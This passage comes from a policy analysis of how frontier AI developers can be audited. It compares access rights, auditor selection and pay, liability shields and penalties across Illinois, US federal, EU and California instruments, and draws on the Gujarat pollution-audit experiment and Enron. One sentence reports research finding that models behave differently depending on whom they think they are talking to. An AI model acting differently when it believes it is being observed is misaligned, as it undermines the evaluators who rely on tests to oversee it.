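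The AI Office also could not fine Northmoor simply for breaking the code, because the code is voluntary. But the Commission's powers give the code some force. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that ignores its commitments on access, even if it promised only to be reasonable, weakens that defence and gives the Commission a reason to use Articles 91 and 92.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

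All these outsiders have to request material before they can see it, so an auditor who does not know that a second set of test results exists will not ask for it. Evaluators who worked in the company every day might hear about it in casual conversation with staff.

The SAFE AI Act, one of two new proposals to compel access, would have government evaluators audit AI companies. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, describing "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. The sponsors released the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

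The evaluators would probably need to see unfinished models as well as finished ones. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. To check that, somebody would have to measure the models repeatedly during training, when a company normally doesn't show them to outsiders.

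The draft also gives the government an unusually strong way to enforce access. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, so a developer seeking approval would have little to gain from obstructing the people who advised on that decision.

California's proposal would use independent auditors instead of officials. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December, with Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas as co-author. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) adds that the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. Covering development fits with resident auditors, since much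 of what they could observe happens long before a release.

In *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses it and thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what that law should have been. Mowshowitz also expects legislators to fix some technical problems, so the clauses on access may change before a vote.

A statute has to give resident auditors a right of access to systems, meetings and staff, as well as desk space. Otherwise, Northmoor could give its auditor a desk and a visitor's badge but no account on the company's network, and only let them move around the building with an escort.

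American nuclear regulation offers a model for writing such a right. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and its regulations entitle them to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Inspectors must still identify themselves and follow security and radiation rules. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to, which serves much the same purpose as the EU rule on logging.

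The comparison needs adjusting for AI because a developer's employees differ widely in what they can see. A salesperson may have little more access than a customer, while a few engineers can reach the weights. A law that promised auditors "employee access" without specifying which employees could give them only a salesperson's access. Charnock and colleagues avoid this by using employees who carry out similar risk assessments as the benchmark.

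Resident evaluators may also grow too friendly with the people they see every day. The nuclear regulator moves its inspectors to another plant after a few years for this reason. Permanent access is a security risk too, because a foreign intelligence service would have years to recruit or hack the same few people.

### Purchases, agreements and courts

Even without a law on AI, a government that buys a model can use the contract to require the seller to allow tests or open its records. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed an OpenAI blueprint that included a "procurement gate", which would tie government purchases to a developer's compliance. The institute found that both the gate and the blueprint's third-party audits relied on methods and deliverables that did not yet exist. Procurement also cannot compel a developer that does not want to sell to the government.

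Testing agreements depend on the developer's consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI institute access to major new models before and after release. The British institute works on similar terms. According to Roll Call, the agency reviews that President Trump ordered in June are also voluntary. However, the US government showed in June that it could use export controls to halt a model's release, which may make companies reluctant to refuse a test.

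Courts can compel broad access, but only after someone has sued. American federal rules let the parties inspect, copy, test or sample relevant items during discovery, the stage at which they exchange evidence. In *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts searched training data on machines that OpenAI controlled. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers reported that OpenAI engineers had erased some of the experts' work, apparently by accident. Judges usually keep such evidence confidential, so the public may learn little until a trial.

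A settlement can give an auditor a lasting right of access to one company. In data-security cases, the US Federal Trade Commission often requires a company to hire an outside assessor and give the assessor all relevant information. California's suit over the Hugging Face hack could end similarly, with OpenAI agreeing to let a named assessor examine how the company contained its models during tests. The parties could make the terms as precise as they liked, but the terms would bind only OpenAI.

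### Who should set the level of access

The European Commission must specify what it wants each time it demands access to a model, so its decision can explicitly name the weights. A contract or court settlement can be just as specific. The Commerce Department could set levels of access for IVOs through minimum requirements or the plans it approves. Illinois, the federal compliance audit and the EU code use general terms such as "reasonably necessary" or "appropriate", so the parties have to work out what they mean.

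Leaving access to negotiation favours the developer. Suppose Northmoor's auditor asks for 20 working days with a version of the model without safeguards, and Northmoor offers five days with the ordinary version. The auditor can accept, resign or complain to the attorney general. Illinois sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so Northmoor loses little by arguing for months, while the auditor has staff to pay. A rule that fixed the access in advance would spare the auditor a fight with its own client.

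Legislators could write the levels of access into the statute, so that developers could not negotiate them away and reluctant officials could not quietly lower them. But statutes become outdated. A statute based on 2024 research might have guaranteed access to activations and gradients but not to copies of the model saved during training. An auditor who later wanted those copies might have had to wait years for the right to see them.

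Technical standards can go into more detail, and experts can revise them without waiting for a vote. The AL1 to AL3 scale would be a reasonable first draft of a standard for evaluating dangerous capabilities, though not for compliance audits. But standards committees depend on people whose employers can spare them, which gives large developers an advantage. A standard also binds nobody until a law or contract refers to it.

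Regulations are probably the best place to set the required levels of access. They bind developers, and an agency can change them faster than a legislature can change a statute. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the agency would also receive regular reports from IVOs on where developers had limited the IVOs' access. But this approach depends on an agency that may lack technical staff or not want to act. Illinois has not clearly given any agency the authority to write such rules for its audits.

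A fixed level of access can also do harm if it is treated as a maximum. If the rules guaranteed AL1, Northmoor's lawyers would answer every further request by saying that the law required only AL1. If the rules guaranteed white-box access for every audit, an auditor who needed only three dates could reach the weights, and so could anyone who stole the auditor's password.

Legislators could avoid both problems by splitting the rules between a statute, regulations and technical standards. The statute would give the auditor a general right to the records, staff, systems and model that the audit reasonably required, and make the developer justify any refusal in writing. Regulations would set the minimum access for each kind of audit: documents and interviews for compliance audits, and versions of the model without safeguards for adequacy audits. Standards would cover technical methods, such as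 how to let an auditor fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. An auditor who needed more than the minimum could still ask for it, but would no longer have to negotiate for the minimum itself.

| Instrument | Who gets in | What they may see | Trigger | Limits | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | Auditor the developer hires | "Materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted documents; model and staff not named | Yearly audit | Developer may restrict notes and copying and require on-site review | Yes, from 2028 |
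| Massachusetts: Senate provision | Independent evaluators | The most capable models, for testing | Required tests for catastrophic risk | Lapses without agreement by 5 January | Only if enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (July text): compliance audit | Auditor the developer hires | Materials, records, staff and systems | Yearly audit | Same security restrictions as Illinois | Only if enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (July text): IVO assessment | Licensed verifier | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems | Continuous assessment | Narrowly tailored security terms; IVO reports limits on access | Only if enacted |
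| EU AI Act: Article 91 | European Commission | Documents and other information | Commission's request | No direct access to the model | Yes |
| EU AI Act: Article 92 and Regulation 2026/1755 | Commission or experts it appoints | Interfaces, source code, weights, hosting infrastructure, up to full employee access | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk | Access must suit the evaluation's purpose; experts owe confidentiality | Yes |
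| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators the developer appoints | Model and information "as appropriate" | Evaluation of a model with systemic risk | Exemptions for similarly safe models and failed searches | Voluntary |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Models before internal or external use | Planned deployment | Most measures start after 18 months | Only if enacted |
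| California: AB 1, the ASSURE Act | Independent auditors inside the company | Work on the most advanced models | Being a covered company | Sponsors may still revise the text | Only if enacted |
| Government purchasing | The buyer or its testers | Whatever the contract provides | A purchase | Reaches only companies that sell to the government | On those that sign |
| Testing agreements | Government institutes | Models before and after release | Developer's consent | Developer can withdraw | Voluntary |
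| Court discovery | Parties to a lawsuit and their experts | Relevant documents, data and items to test | A lawsuit | Confidentiality orders | Yes |
| Settlement orders | A named assessor | Whatever the order provides | A settled case | Covers one company | Yes |

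## Who chooses, pays and licenses the auditor

An auditor with a right to full access may still have reasons not to use it. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again next year has to consider how the client will react to its report.

Suppose Northmoor's audit earns the auditor a profit of $1 million a year, and a lenient auditor could expect to keep the work for ten years. If a critical report has a 50% chance of losing the client, honesty costs the auditor $5 million on average. Leniency costs the auditor money only if somebody finds out. For honesty to be more profitable, the loss from being exposed would have to exceed $100 million if the chance of exposure were 5%, or $25 million if it were 20%.

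Most auditors also care about their reputation and about doing the job properly. But changing who pays them would not stop evaluators who work inside a developer from growing too friendly with its staff. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who called Amodei's plan to place evaluators inside Anthropic "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

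### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on paying auditors differently comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to hire a certified auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. A plant could not use the same audit firm for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

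In practice, plants could buy a favorable report. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the regulator. The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two nearly equal groups. One group carried on as before. In the other, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched those of the colleges. The more accurate half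 earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often with figures just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to do this, which cut the share to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly on the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

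The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings normally vary. Nearly all of this reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because an honest report mattered most to plants that faced severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where emissions exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they were less than one and a half times the limit.

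Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. They argue that the parts support one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

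### What carries over to a handful of AI developers

An AI auditor whose client can replace it faces the same temptation. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other industries, and AI differs in three ways that matter.

Repeat checks suit compliance audits better than adequacy assessments. A second AI auditor could check whether Northmoor's logs show a test on 3 March, much as a laboratory can measure the same wastewater twice and compare the results. But two honest assessors might disagree about whether Northmoor's safeguards are good enough, and a bonus for agreeing with the second would encourage the first to give the conventional answer.

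Learning how a frontier developer works also takes much longer than sampling emissions from a chimney. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors must first learn a client's business. An AI auditor might need a three-year term, during which the developer could not dismiss it.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. With five AI developers and perhaps four suitable auditors, a regulator would have few auditors left to choose from at random after excluding conflicts of interest. Duflo and colleagues point out that recent American history gives little reason to rely on auditors' concern for their reputation, even in very concentrated markets, where having few competitors might give them more to lose.

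### Enron and the regulation of financial auditors

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in off-the-books partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen removed him from Enron work. Andersen employees later shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict three years later, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

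Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The Act made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, and required audit firms to replace the partner in charge after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit regulator that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine or bar them.

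The company still pays and can keep the same audit firm indefinitely. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change firms regularly, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The European Union later did, generally with a ten-year limit and some extensions.

Inspection seems to have improved audits. Some countries kept the PCAOB's inspectors out, so only some foreign companies listed in the United States had auditors who could expect an inspection. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared the two groups in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016). Auditors subject to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and warned more often that a client might fail, and their clients manipulated earnings less.

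Many audits are still poor. PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% of those inspected in 2024. Inspectors pick riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better.

Inspections can also fail if auditors learn about them in advance. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly by hiring the regulator's former employees. It used the lists to improve its paperwork, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty. Gujarat's repeat visits would also have failed if the colleges had warned the auditors, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that such collusion could develop over time.

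The rules for AI auditors differ mainly in who can appoint them and who can take away their work.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can bar a bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | The developer | The developer | The audit clause names nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (July text): compliance audit | The developer | The developer | The audit clause names nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (July text): IVO assessment | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The Commerce Department |
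| California's SB 813 (voluntary) | The developer, from a state-approved list | The developer, at market rates | The Government Operations Agency |
| Assignment, as in Gujarat | The regulator | A central fund | The regulator |
| Public auditor | The government | Taxpayers or a levy | The government |

### Illinois leaves the choice to the developer

The Illinois General Assembly dealt with the crudest conflicts of interest by banning financial interests and fees that depend on the result. The audit report must also disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. But Northmoor can still penalize an auditor for a critical report by replacing it the following January.

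The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares in Northmoor would plainly count. A $3 million contract to help Northmoor write its safety framework might not, although the auditor would then be checking compliance with its own work. The Act does not expressly ban consulting, require lead auditors to rotate, or stop one from taking a job at Northmoor the day after signing the report.

Illinois could make it harder for AI developers to shop for a lenient auditor without creating a new agency. Companies listed in the United States must announce a change of auditor within four business days and say whether they had disagreed with the old one. A similar rule for AI developers would cost almost nothing. The legislature could also require audit contracts of at least three years that a developer could end early only with the attorney general's consent.

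Anthropic's proposal would also let developers choose their evaluators. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) quotes the company's framework, under which an evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer, and the people conducting the review could not have major conflicts of interest. Evaluators could publish most of their concerns, including any about the developer's conduct during the review. This would make it riskier for a developer to obstruct an evaluator, but the developer could still hire a more lenient one next time.

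### Licences for verifiers

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would require very large developers to hire an IVO that had convinced the Commerce Department of its independence from the AI industry. The department would write rules on conflicts of interest, and IVOs would have to report their funding sources and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders.

An IVO funded entirely by fees from five AI companies would struggle to show that it was independent of the industry. The bill does not resolve this problem, but it would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the IVO market and any threats to IVOs' independence.

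The threat of losing a licence would play the same role for IVOs as exposure does for Northmoor's auditor in the example. The department would have to revoke a licence if the IVO had misled it, if a change compromised the IVO's independence, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. It would also have to revoke the licence if a model that the IVO had verified turned out not to control catastrophic risk well enough. In this last case, an IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

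That gives an IVO good reason to report bad news. It may also encourage the IVO to report everything, since warning about 40 possible weaknesses protects its licence better than warning about only the three that matter. The department could discourage this by requiring IVOs to rank their findings.

A regulator may hesitate to revoke an auditor's licence when there are few auditors. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of giant accounting firms from five to four. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of pursuing a conviction that might have destroyed that firm too. If only two IVOs could assess the largest developers, revoking one licence would leave the other with a monopoly. The department would need lesser penalties, such as fines or a ban on new clients.

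### Whether to shield verifiers from lawsuits

The July bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits. If a model assessed by a licensed IVO caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and only if the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused the harm. They would have to prove this by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. So a hospital group that lost $2 billion of equipment in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately lied.

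There is a practical case for giving IVOs some protection from liability. An IVO with $50 million in assets could not pay for a $500 billion disaster, and it might struggle to buy insurance against one. Without protection, the most careful organisations might refuse the work and leave it to firms with little to lose.

The argument against immunity is that an auditor that cannot be sued has less reason to be careful. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) argues that immunity generally relieves people of the responsibility to take care and forces victims to absorb losses they did not cause. The committee was discussing protection for developers, but the reasoning applies to auditors too. The risk of losing its licence gives an IVO a reason to be careful, but only if the department is willing to revoke it.

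A cap on damages would be a better compromise than near-total immunity. Germany, for instance, limits what financial auditors owe for ordinary negligence. Congress could set the cap at several times the IVO's fee, require insurance up to that amount, and remove the cap for deliberate misconduct. The IVO could then survive an honest mistake, and its insurer would have a reason to check its work.

### The state bills that Fathom promotes

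Much of the push for IVOs in the states comes from the nonprofit Fathom. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported in October that Fathom was seeking sponsors in several states for IVO bills, which would offer companies some legal protection in return for voluntary verification.

The first version of California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, shows how a licensing law can go wrong. The California Senate Judiciary Committee found that the attorney general would have had to approve at least one certifier but could not have changed any applicant's plan. Certifiers would have audited their own independence every year. Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself, and told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified. Fathom says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers. Legislators still had reason to be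 wary, because the bill could have created work for Fathom, which had helped to design the selection process.

The version that became law in September 2026 has stronger safeguards. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approving IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses. An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but may not depend on that company for its operations or management.

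But California will not set its own standards for what these IVOs check. An earlier draft would have given that job to a seven-member state commission, with two members from businesses that develop or use AI. BSA, a software trade association whose members include OpenAI, welcomed the removal of both the commission and the standards in August. It argues that impact assessments and risk management programmes can ensure responsible AI without the problems of third-party audits. Without common standards, a developer can choose the approved IVO whose methods suit it best.

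Miranda Bogen told CIO Dive that SB 813 and AB 1405, the law creating a register of AI auditors, are a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill, HB 5222, for a smaller pilot of up to five IVOs under the state's consumer protection department. The University of Connecticut would evaluate the results. The pilot could show whether competing IVOs become stricter or more lenient, if the researchers see the assessments of companies that failed as well as those that passed.

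### Who could do the work in 2026

Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois requirements to significantly reduce the pool of auditors in the short term. Accounting firms know how to audit but may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

Nonprofit research groups have examined frontier models most closely. METR is funded by donations and does not charge developers for its evaluations. Krywko also describes Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that found models behaving slightly differently depending on whom they thought they were talking to. These groups do not have to please a client because donations fund them, but they still depend on developers for access and often for computing. Illinois would probably not treat free computing credits, like those METR used at OpenAI, as a financial interest, but a developer could refuse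 credits to a group that had criticised it.

Commercial specialists include security companies such as Irregular, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic and has raised venture capital. These firms can grow faster than charities because they charge for their work. They also have more to lose if one of their few large clients leaves.

The big accounting firms have thousands of trained auditors, but they also do business with AI companies. In 2024, PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and the product's largest customer. Deloitte agreed in 2025 to make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 of its employees. PwC could hardly audit OpenAI independently while earning money from selling its product, though it might be able to audit Google.

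Personal ties are common too, because until recently few people outside the developers had worked on frontier models. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Miles Brundage, first author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, both used to work at OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, is also a major donor to AI safety groups. None of this shows that anyone has softened a finding, and former employees may know best where to look. A rule against all such ties would exclude many of the best candidates. It would be more workable to publish the ties and bar people from auditing their former employers for a year or two.

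Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because only someone with the same expertise can judge each person's work. Meeting that standard would make the shortage worse, though a compliance audit probably doesn't need to meet it.

### Assignment by a regulator

If a regulator appointed the auditors, developers could no longer reward them for leniency. The idea has few precedents. In every market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its auditor directly. That same year, Britain's financial regulators gained the power to appoint an expert to examine a bank at the bank's expense.

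The United States came close to a similar reform after the financial crisis. Banks had chosen and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and many bonds with top ratings later failed. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign agencies to rate bonds. Congress ordered a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never introduced the system.

Assigning auditors to AI developers would be cheap. If an audit cost $5 million, as in the earlier example, auditing five developers once a year would cost $25 million. Repeating a fifth of the work would add $5 million. A levy proportional to revenue could raise the money, so a company like Northmoor would pay less than Google.

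A developer might reasonably worry that the regulator would choose an incompetent auditor or one with ties to a competitor. The developer should be able to object on those grounds, but the regulator should make the final decision. The regulator would also need some of an auditor's expertise to judge which auditors are good.

### Audits run by government

There are only about five leading developers, so a government may not need a market of auditors. A single public body could learn how each company works and compare them directly. Its inspectors' salaries would not depend on what they found. It could also start sooner than the IVOs in the July FRONTIER Act, which would need licences first. Britain and the United States already have institutes that test frontier models and could take on some of this work once they had the legal power.

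Public inspectors are not automatically independent. Before the financial crisis, American banks could choose between federal supervisors that depended on their fees. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, and Congress abolished that office after several institutions it supervised failed. A single AI inspector would not have to compete for fees, but ministers might press it to favour a national champion or punish a company that had displeased them. A government that uses a model in its armed forces also has an interest in the inspector finding that model safe.

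The harder problem is hiring enough specialists. If continuous assessment took 20 specialists per developer, a public body would need 100 to cover five developers. Ordinary federal salaries stop at just under $200,000, while leading developers pay experienced researchers several times as much. Britain's AI Security Institute has still recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has built a technical staff of roughly 100 since 2023. But it had exceptional political support, which an American agency cannot count on from one administration to the next.

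Governments could get much of the independence of public audits with far fewer public employees by appointing private auditors and repeating part of their work. If each developer's audit takes 20 specialists, auditing five developers would take 100 public employees, while rechecking a fifth of the private auditors' work would take about 20. Governments could start with compliance audits, where a second auditor examining the same records should reach the same conclusion.

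## What follows from an audit finding

Even an independent auditor can only report what it finds, and somebody else has to act on it. Suppose Northmoor's auditor delivers its report on 1 October 2028, and its main finding is that Northmoor missed the biological-weapons test before the 14 March release.

### From the report to the courtroom in Illinois

The Act passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to describe and explain this deviation, and the lead auditor to sign the report to certify the results. It does not require the auditor to send the report to anyone except Northmoor. Northmoor then has until 31 October to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. By then, customers will have been using the untested version for more than seven months, and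 Northmoor may already have replaced it.

Northmoor writes the summary itself, so it can open with the 39 promises it kept. Leaving out the missed test would be risky, because the Act bans large developers from making materially misleading statements about how well they follow their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The auditor's finding has no legal force of its own. To penalise Northmoor, the attorney general has to sue and persuade a court that the company broke its framework. The auditor's notes would have helped, but Northmoor did not allow any, and the Act does not require anyone to keep them.

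Nobody else can sue for these penalties. The Act gives victims no new right to sue, but it leaves their existing legal remedies intact. A person harmed by the model could bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the published report as evidence of what Northmoor knew. The agency can impose fines of $1,000 a day without going to court, but only for problems with the separate ownership statements.

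The penalty clause covers five failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a banned statement, not having the audit, not reporting a serious incident and not following the framework. It does not penalize a company for receiving a bad audit report or ignoring the auditor's advice. If Northmoor rejects the recommendation to retest after every round of fine-tuning but still tests every release next year, it has broken no rule. If it misses another test, it will find it hard to call the second failure an oversight, and the maximum penalty will rise from $1 million to $3 million.

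Skipping an audit and breaking the framework are separate violations, so a company that hires no auditor is still liable for a missed test, but it is much less likely to be caught. The audit in the earlier example cost $5 million, while the penalty for skipping one is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. If only the penalties mattered, a developer that expected a damaging report would do better to pay the fine every year. But the attorney general and the press would notice the missing report, and the embarrassment would probably deter a well-known company more than the fine.

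The Act also leaves courts to decide how to count some violations. If Northmoor released three untested versions, it might have committed one violation or three. The penalty clause allows only monetary penalties, so the attorney general could not use it to make Northmoor run the missing test or withdraw the model.

Audit findings will have even fewer consequences before 2028. The six companies in the White House accord have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan. Directors may therefore hear about a problem, but nothing in the accord compels them to fix it.

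### Corrections under the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would treat the yearly compliance audit much as Illinois does, but it has a faster and more demanding procedure for assessments by IVOs. Suppose Northmoor has grown to $10 billion in annual revenue and spends enough on AI to need an IVO assessment.

The Commerce Department would receive the IVO's report at the same time as Northmoor, so the company could not keep bad findings from the department for a time. The report would have to identify any serious weakness and recommend corrections. A senior person at the IVO would certify that the report was accurate and omitted nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and free from conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the department's rules. The bill's fines apply only to developers, so the main sanction for a false certificate would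 be the loss of the IVO's licence.

If the report arrived on 1 October, Northmoor would have until 15 October to tell the IVO in writing what it had done or intended to do about each recommendation. The IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether this was enough. By 31 October, Northmoor would have to send that opinion to the department with a summary of the findings, and publish its own summary and a redacted copy of the report.

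It is less clear that Northmoor would have to make the corrections. The bill would penalise a developer for not describing its plans or for materially misrepresenting them to the department, but the penalty clause does not mention failing to fix the problem. Northmoor could apparently avoid a penalty by replying that it intended to do nothing, forwarding the IVO's unfavourable opinion and publishing everything on time. Bullock noticed a similar uncertainty in the June draft.

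The department could close some of this gap. It would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and it could order an extra assessment to check whether Northmoor had done what it promised. Even so, Congress would do better to put the duty in the statute. A developer should have to carry out each recommendation by a set date or, because the IVO could be wrong, convince the department that another remedy would work as well.

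### Orders to stop a model

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would take effect on delivery and last up to 45 days, with a hearing if the developer asked for one within ten days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it based on new findings. Either order would normally cover fine-tuned copies too, so Northmoor could not avoid it by retraining the model slightly.

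This power would not help with most bad findings. If an IVO concluded that Northmoor's 100 textbook questions were a poor test of biological risk, the safeguards might well be inadequate even though no catastrophe was imminent. Officials could publicise the weakness and demand more assessments, but they could not stop the release on that ground.

The July bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the bill would have prevented June's export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5, since officials can often describe the same danger as either a catastrophic risk or a threat to national security.

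Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models. Without binding safety standards, officials would presumably have to show that a particular model was dangerous, because they could not point to a standard it had failed. Under the MONITOR Act, they could simply refuse approval. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards. Hashim and colleagues report that its emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, well before most of the bill.

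Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can already ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that refuses. But no compulsory audit supplies the evidence for these measures, so the Commission has to gather it with its own powers.

### The penalties for a developer with $10 billion in revenue

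The table shows the most that Northmoor could pay at its new size. The federal figures assume a violation that lasts 90 days.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue | Time Northmoor takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 0.03% | About 2 hours 40 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), $1 million a day | $90 million | 0.9% | 3.3 days |
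| EU AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $300 million | 3% | 11 days |

How well these fines deter a company depends on what it gains by breaking the rule. In the earlier example, rivals took $50 million of profit from a developer that delayed a release by three weeks. If repeating the biological test would cause the same delay, a $1 million fine would not make Northmoor wait, even if it were certain to be caught. A $90 million fine would make it wait if the chance of paying were above 56%, and a $300 million fine would if the chance were above 17%.

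The federal maximum of $90 million is also uncertain. A developer that withholds its audit report commits a new violation each day until it publishes, but a missed test is harder to classify. The government could argue that the violation continued for as long as customers used the untested model, while Northmoor could argue that it ended on the day of the release. If Northmoor won, the maximum would fall to $1 million, the same as in Illinois.

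A daily penalty is harder on smaller companies. Ninety days of penalties would cost a developer with $600 million in revenue 15% of that revenue, if the bill covered the developer at all. The European ceiling would be about 3%. For Northmoor at its new size, the federal penalty would take 300 days to reach the European ceiling. Legislators in Illinois could avoid both problems by tying the maximum penalty to revenue, as the EU does.

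The July bill's heaviest penalties are for disobeying an emergency order. They could reach $10 million a day, or $900 million over 90 days, and a person who wilfully broke the order could face up to ten years in prison.

### Who decides what the public may read

In Illinois, Northmoor makes the redactions. It may remove only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify what it removes, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the removed text for five years.

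These grounds should be enough to protect real secrets. Northmoor could reasonably hide prompts that defeat its safeguards, but it would struggle to justify hiding the dates of the test, the fine-tuning and the release, which would be useless to a terrorist or a competitor. But outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction marked "public safety" covers prompts or dates.

State officials are not much better placed, because the Act entitles the agency and the attorney general only to a redacted version of the audit report on request. Another clause exempts unredacted reports and the auditor's working papers from public-records requests if officials have them, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some, but no clause requires Northmoor to hand them over. An attorney general who suspected that a redacted paragraph described a second missed test would probably have to use general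 investigative powers to get the full report, or sue and demand it as evidence.

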